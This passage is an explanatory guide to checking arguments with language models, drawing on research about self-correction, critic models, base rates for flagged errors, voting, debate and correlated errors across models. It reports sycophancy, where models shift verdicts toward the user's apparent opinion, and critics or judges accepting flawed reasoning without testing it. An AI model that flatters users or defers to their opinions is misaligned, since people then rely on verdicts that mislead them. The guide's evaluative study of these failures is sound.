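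Research on consistency comes close to testing this check. Potash found that larger gaps between a model's related answers went with larger errors, although the gap didn't show which answer was wrong. The check misses any mistake a model makes consistently. For example, a model that overlooks claim (1) could reply that there is no conflict and that all three claims can be true, and both replies would be wrong.

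### Hide which side the user favours

A user who asks "Someone holds these three claims. Can they all be true?" reveals less of their own opinion than one who writes "I think I've shown that these claims fit together." For a more thorough check, the user can ask in two separate sessions, seeming to accept the argument in one and to doubt it in the other. If the model's verdict changes, the user's apparent opinion is influencing it.

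Hiding the user's opinion is meant to reduce sycophancy, which is most likely to make a model miss a conflict when the argument is the user's own. A follow-up that expresses doubt also reveals the user's opinion, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answer makes the model less accurate. Hiding the opinion won't catch errors unrelated to it. The benefit may also be smaller than expected, because models in BrokenMath accepted more false theorems when the theorems appeared to be their own ideas.

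### Fix the meaning of key words

A user can define "harm" before asking whether the three claims conflict. The claims conflict whether "harm" means suffering or thwarted wishes, as long as it means the same thing in all three. If a model replies that the claims are consistent, the user should ask what "harm" means in each one.

Defining an ambiguous word catches conflicts that a model misses, or wrongly reports, because the word has two senses. It won't help if the user overlooks the word. Shen and colleagues found that equivocation was the most effective fallacy against Llama models, but that doesn't show that a definition solves the problem. A model may also depart from the definition, as GPT-5.2 did with one of ProofGrid's stated rules. Having the model rewrite each claim with the definition in place of the word makes this easier to see.

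### Asking a model to correct itself

All of these checks take more effort than typing "check your answer". Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this request made the models of the time less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some earlier researchers reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which a user can't do.

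Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer against explicit conditions. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to check. After review, Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

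The benefit was much smaller on difficult exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because the review corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong. A user who saw the model change its answer would have had little reason to prefer the new one. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with taking several fresh answers, so some of the gains may come from having a second try.

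These results favour asking a model to check something specific rather than asking "Is your reasoning right?", which gives it no stated conditions to check. Given a proposed counterexample to an argument about the promise, the model has to check whether the premises are true and the conclusion false in that case, much as it would check whether given values satisfy a formula.

### Models as critics

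A critic model looks for flaws in its own text or someone else's. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of correct and flawed reasoning in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and described the errors, so the researchers could test whether a critic had found the real flaw.

On graduate-level science questions, o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions but identified the first error in only 61.8% of them. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. On medical questions, the same model accepted every correct solution but also accepted 22% of the flawed ones. A model used as a critic can therefore be too strict in one subject and too lenient in another.

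The flawed science solutions all argued for a wrong answer, so a critic could reject them by working out the right answer itself. Recchia and colleagues ruled this out with a set of explanations that were right about whether a program worked but gave bad reasons. The best model identified the problem in only 24% of them. Human programmers did hardly better, at 26%, and the experts often disagreed about what the problem was, so the task may be partly ambiguous. Still, a critic may well miss bad reasons in an argument whose conclusion the user already accepts.

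The models in FindTheFlaws are now old. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested newer ones on 888 proofs that models had written and experts had assessed:

| Critic | Accepted valid proofs | Rejected invalid proofs | Rejected them with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
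| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote better proofs than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the undergraduate problems in the same benchmark, but missed far more errors when checking proofs. A model's skill at producing arguments is therefore a poor guide to its skill at checking them. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so the models would probably do better on a typical proof.

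Critics often accept claims that a proof only partly justifies. In an example from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a solution made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and the critic accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

A polished critique can also mislead. In one example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17, but changed its answer to 7 after a reviewing model rejected it by citing an irrelevant theorem about circles. In another, a weak reviewer fluently restated a wrong solution and approved it. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

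### What a flag is worth

When a critic flags a step, the chance that the step is really wrong depends on how many wrong steps there were to begin with. Suppose that 5% of steps are wrong, and that a checker catches 75% of those but also flags 12% of the good ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. In 2,000 steps, they give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
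| Wrong steps | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Good steps | 228 | 1,672 | 1,900 |
| Total | 303 | 1,697 | 2,000 |

Only 75 of the 303 flags, about 25%, point to real errors. Of the 1,697 steps without a flag, 25 are wrong, or about 1.5%. In general, if *e* is the share of steps that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of good steps that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

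The checker is useful, because a flagged step is about 17 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. But a user who rewrote every flagged step would change three correct steps for every wrong one. In a much worse argument, with 30% of its steps wrong, about 73% of the flagged steps would be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to whole proofs. If half the proofs in a set were invalid, then at the rates Kong and colleagues measured, about 91% of Claude Opus 4.8's rejections would be correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.5's. About 39% of the proofs Opus accepted would be invalid, compared with 25% of those GPT-5.5 accepted. Opus's rejections would therefore be more reliable than GPT-5.5's, but its acceptances would be less reliable.

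Telling a critic to be strict tends to raise the false-alarm rate. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that prompts tuned to detect errors flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If the false-alarm rate in the example about steps were 37.3% instead of 12%, only about 10% of the flags would be real. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can also lead models to report faults in correct code.

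However, some apparent false alarms point to real errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined cases where a strong model had rejected a supposedly correct proof, and found that most of the rejections identified serious errors that the human annotators had missed. Smaller models, however, raised many baseless objections.

How far a user can trust an objection also depends on its kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) ran AI reviewers on real scientific papers with no planted errors and had a panel judge their objections. The panel found 3% of the leading systems' general objections clearly false, compared with 30% of objections to the mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A claim that a particular step is invalid is more like the mathematical objections than the general ones, so a user should confirm it before changing the argument.

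### Repeated answers and debate

A user can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students had collected from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question. Higher agreement was only weakly associated with higher accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. At the same level of agreement, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step, was wrong 28% of the time.

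The percentages come from 2025 models answering hard questions, so they won't carry over to a newer model or an easier argument. But the reason for the failures probably still applies. If a model has a fixed misconception, every sample will contain it. A user who gets conflicting answers to the same question therefore has good reason to look closer, but getting the same answer each time is a poor reason to stop checking.

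In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers or criticise each other's answers. A user could have one session argue that the three claims about the promise conflict and another argue that they don't, then compare their arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe several experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an assigned answer. They also raise the worry that a debater will choose whichever answer is easier to defend.

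Simple voting can be more accurate than debate. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%. However, voting only works when answers can match exactly, and debate gives the user reasons to examine.

A model judge may accept an explanation without examining it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied the mistakes that model judges made on coloured-grid puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples. In 89% to 100% of the cases where a judge approved a wrong answer, it had adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly. Critics made the same mistake. A user can guard against this by giving the critic the premises and the conclusion without the original explanation, and asking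 it to work out whether the conclusion follows.

### Second opinions from other models

Asking a model from a different company is not a fully independent check, because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

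Suppose a user asks a second model for its opinion, and each model gets 80% of such questions right. If their errors were independent, about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. If instead the second model erred on half of the questions the first got wrong, and they chose the same option in 60% of those cases, about 8% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. That is still much lower than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but four times the rate for independent errors.

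Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average.

The evidence is a little more encouraging for finding flaws, because two reviewers can raise different objections without having to outvote each other. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 texts with planted errors. Two reviews by Claude, which had written the texts, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different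 one. A lightweight model from another company was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

### Ten minutes, or a day

The following order of checks is a recommendation drawn from this evidence. None of the experiments tested the sequence as a whole.

With ten minutes:

1. Define the words that the argument depends on, because every later answer depends on them too.
2. Number the claims and ask whether the conclusion follows, or whether the claims can all be true, without revealing which answer you would like. Ask which premises the answer uses.
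3. Choose the step that would do most damage if it were wrong. Put it in a fresh session and ask for a counterexample.
4. Check the counterexample yourself. If the model can't find one, spend a minute looking for your own.

With a day:

1. Go through the ten-minute checks for every step that the conclusion needs. Start with the steps you find most convincing, since both people and models are bad at spotting poor reasons for a conclusion that seems right.
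2. For any step still in doubt, replace the content and ask the opposite question in a new session.
3. Give the whole argument to the most capable critic available, preferably from a different company. Ask it to quote the faulty step and explain the fault, and treat each objection as a lead.
4. If the premises are precise enough to formalise, run a solver on them and compare the translation with the original wording.
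5. Take whatever remains in dispute to someone who knows the subject, and show them the premises and the step before the model's verdict.
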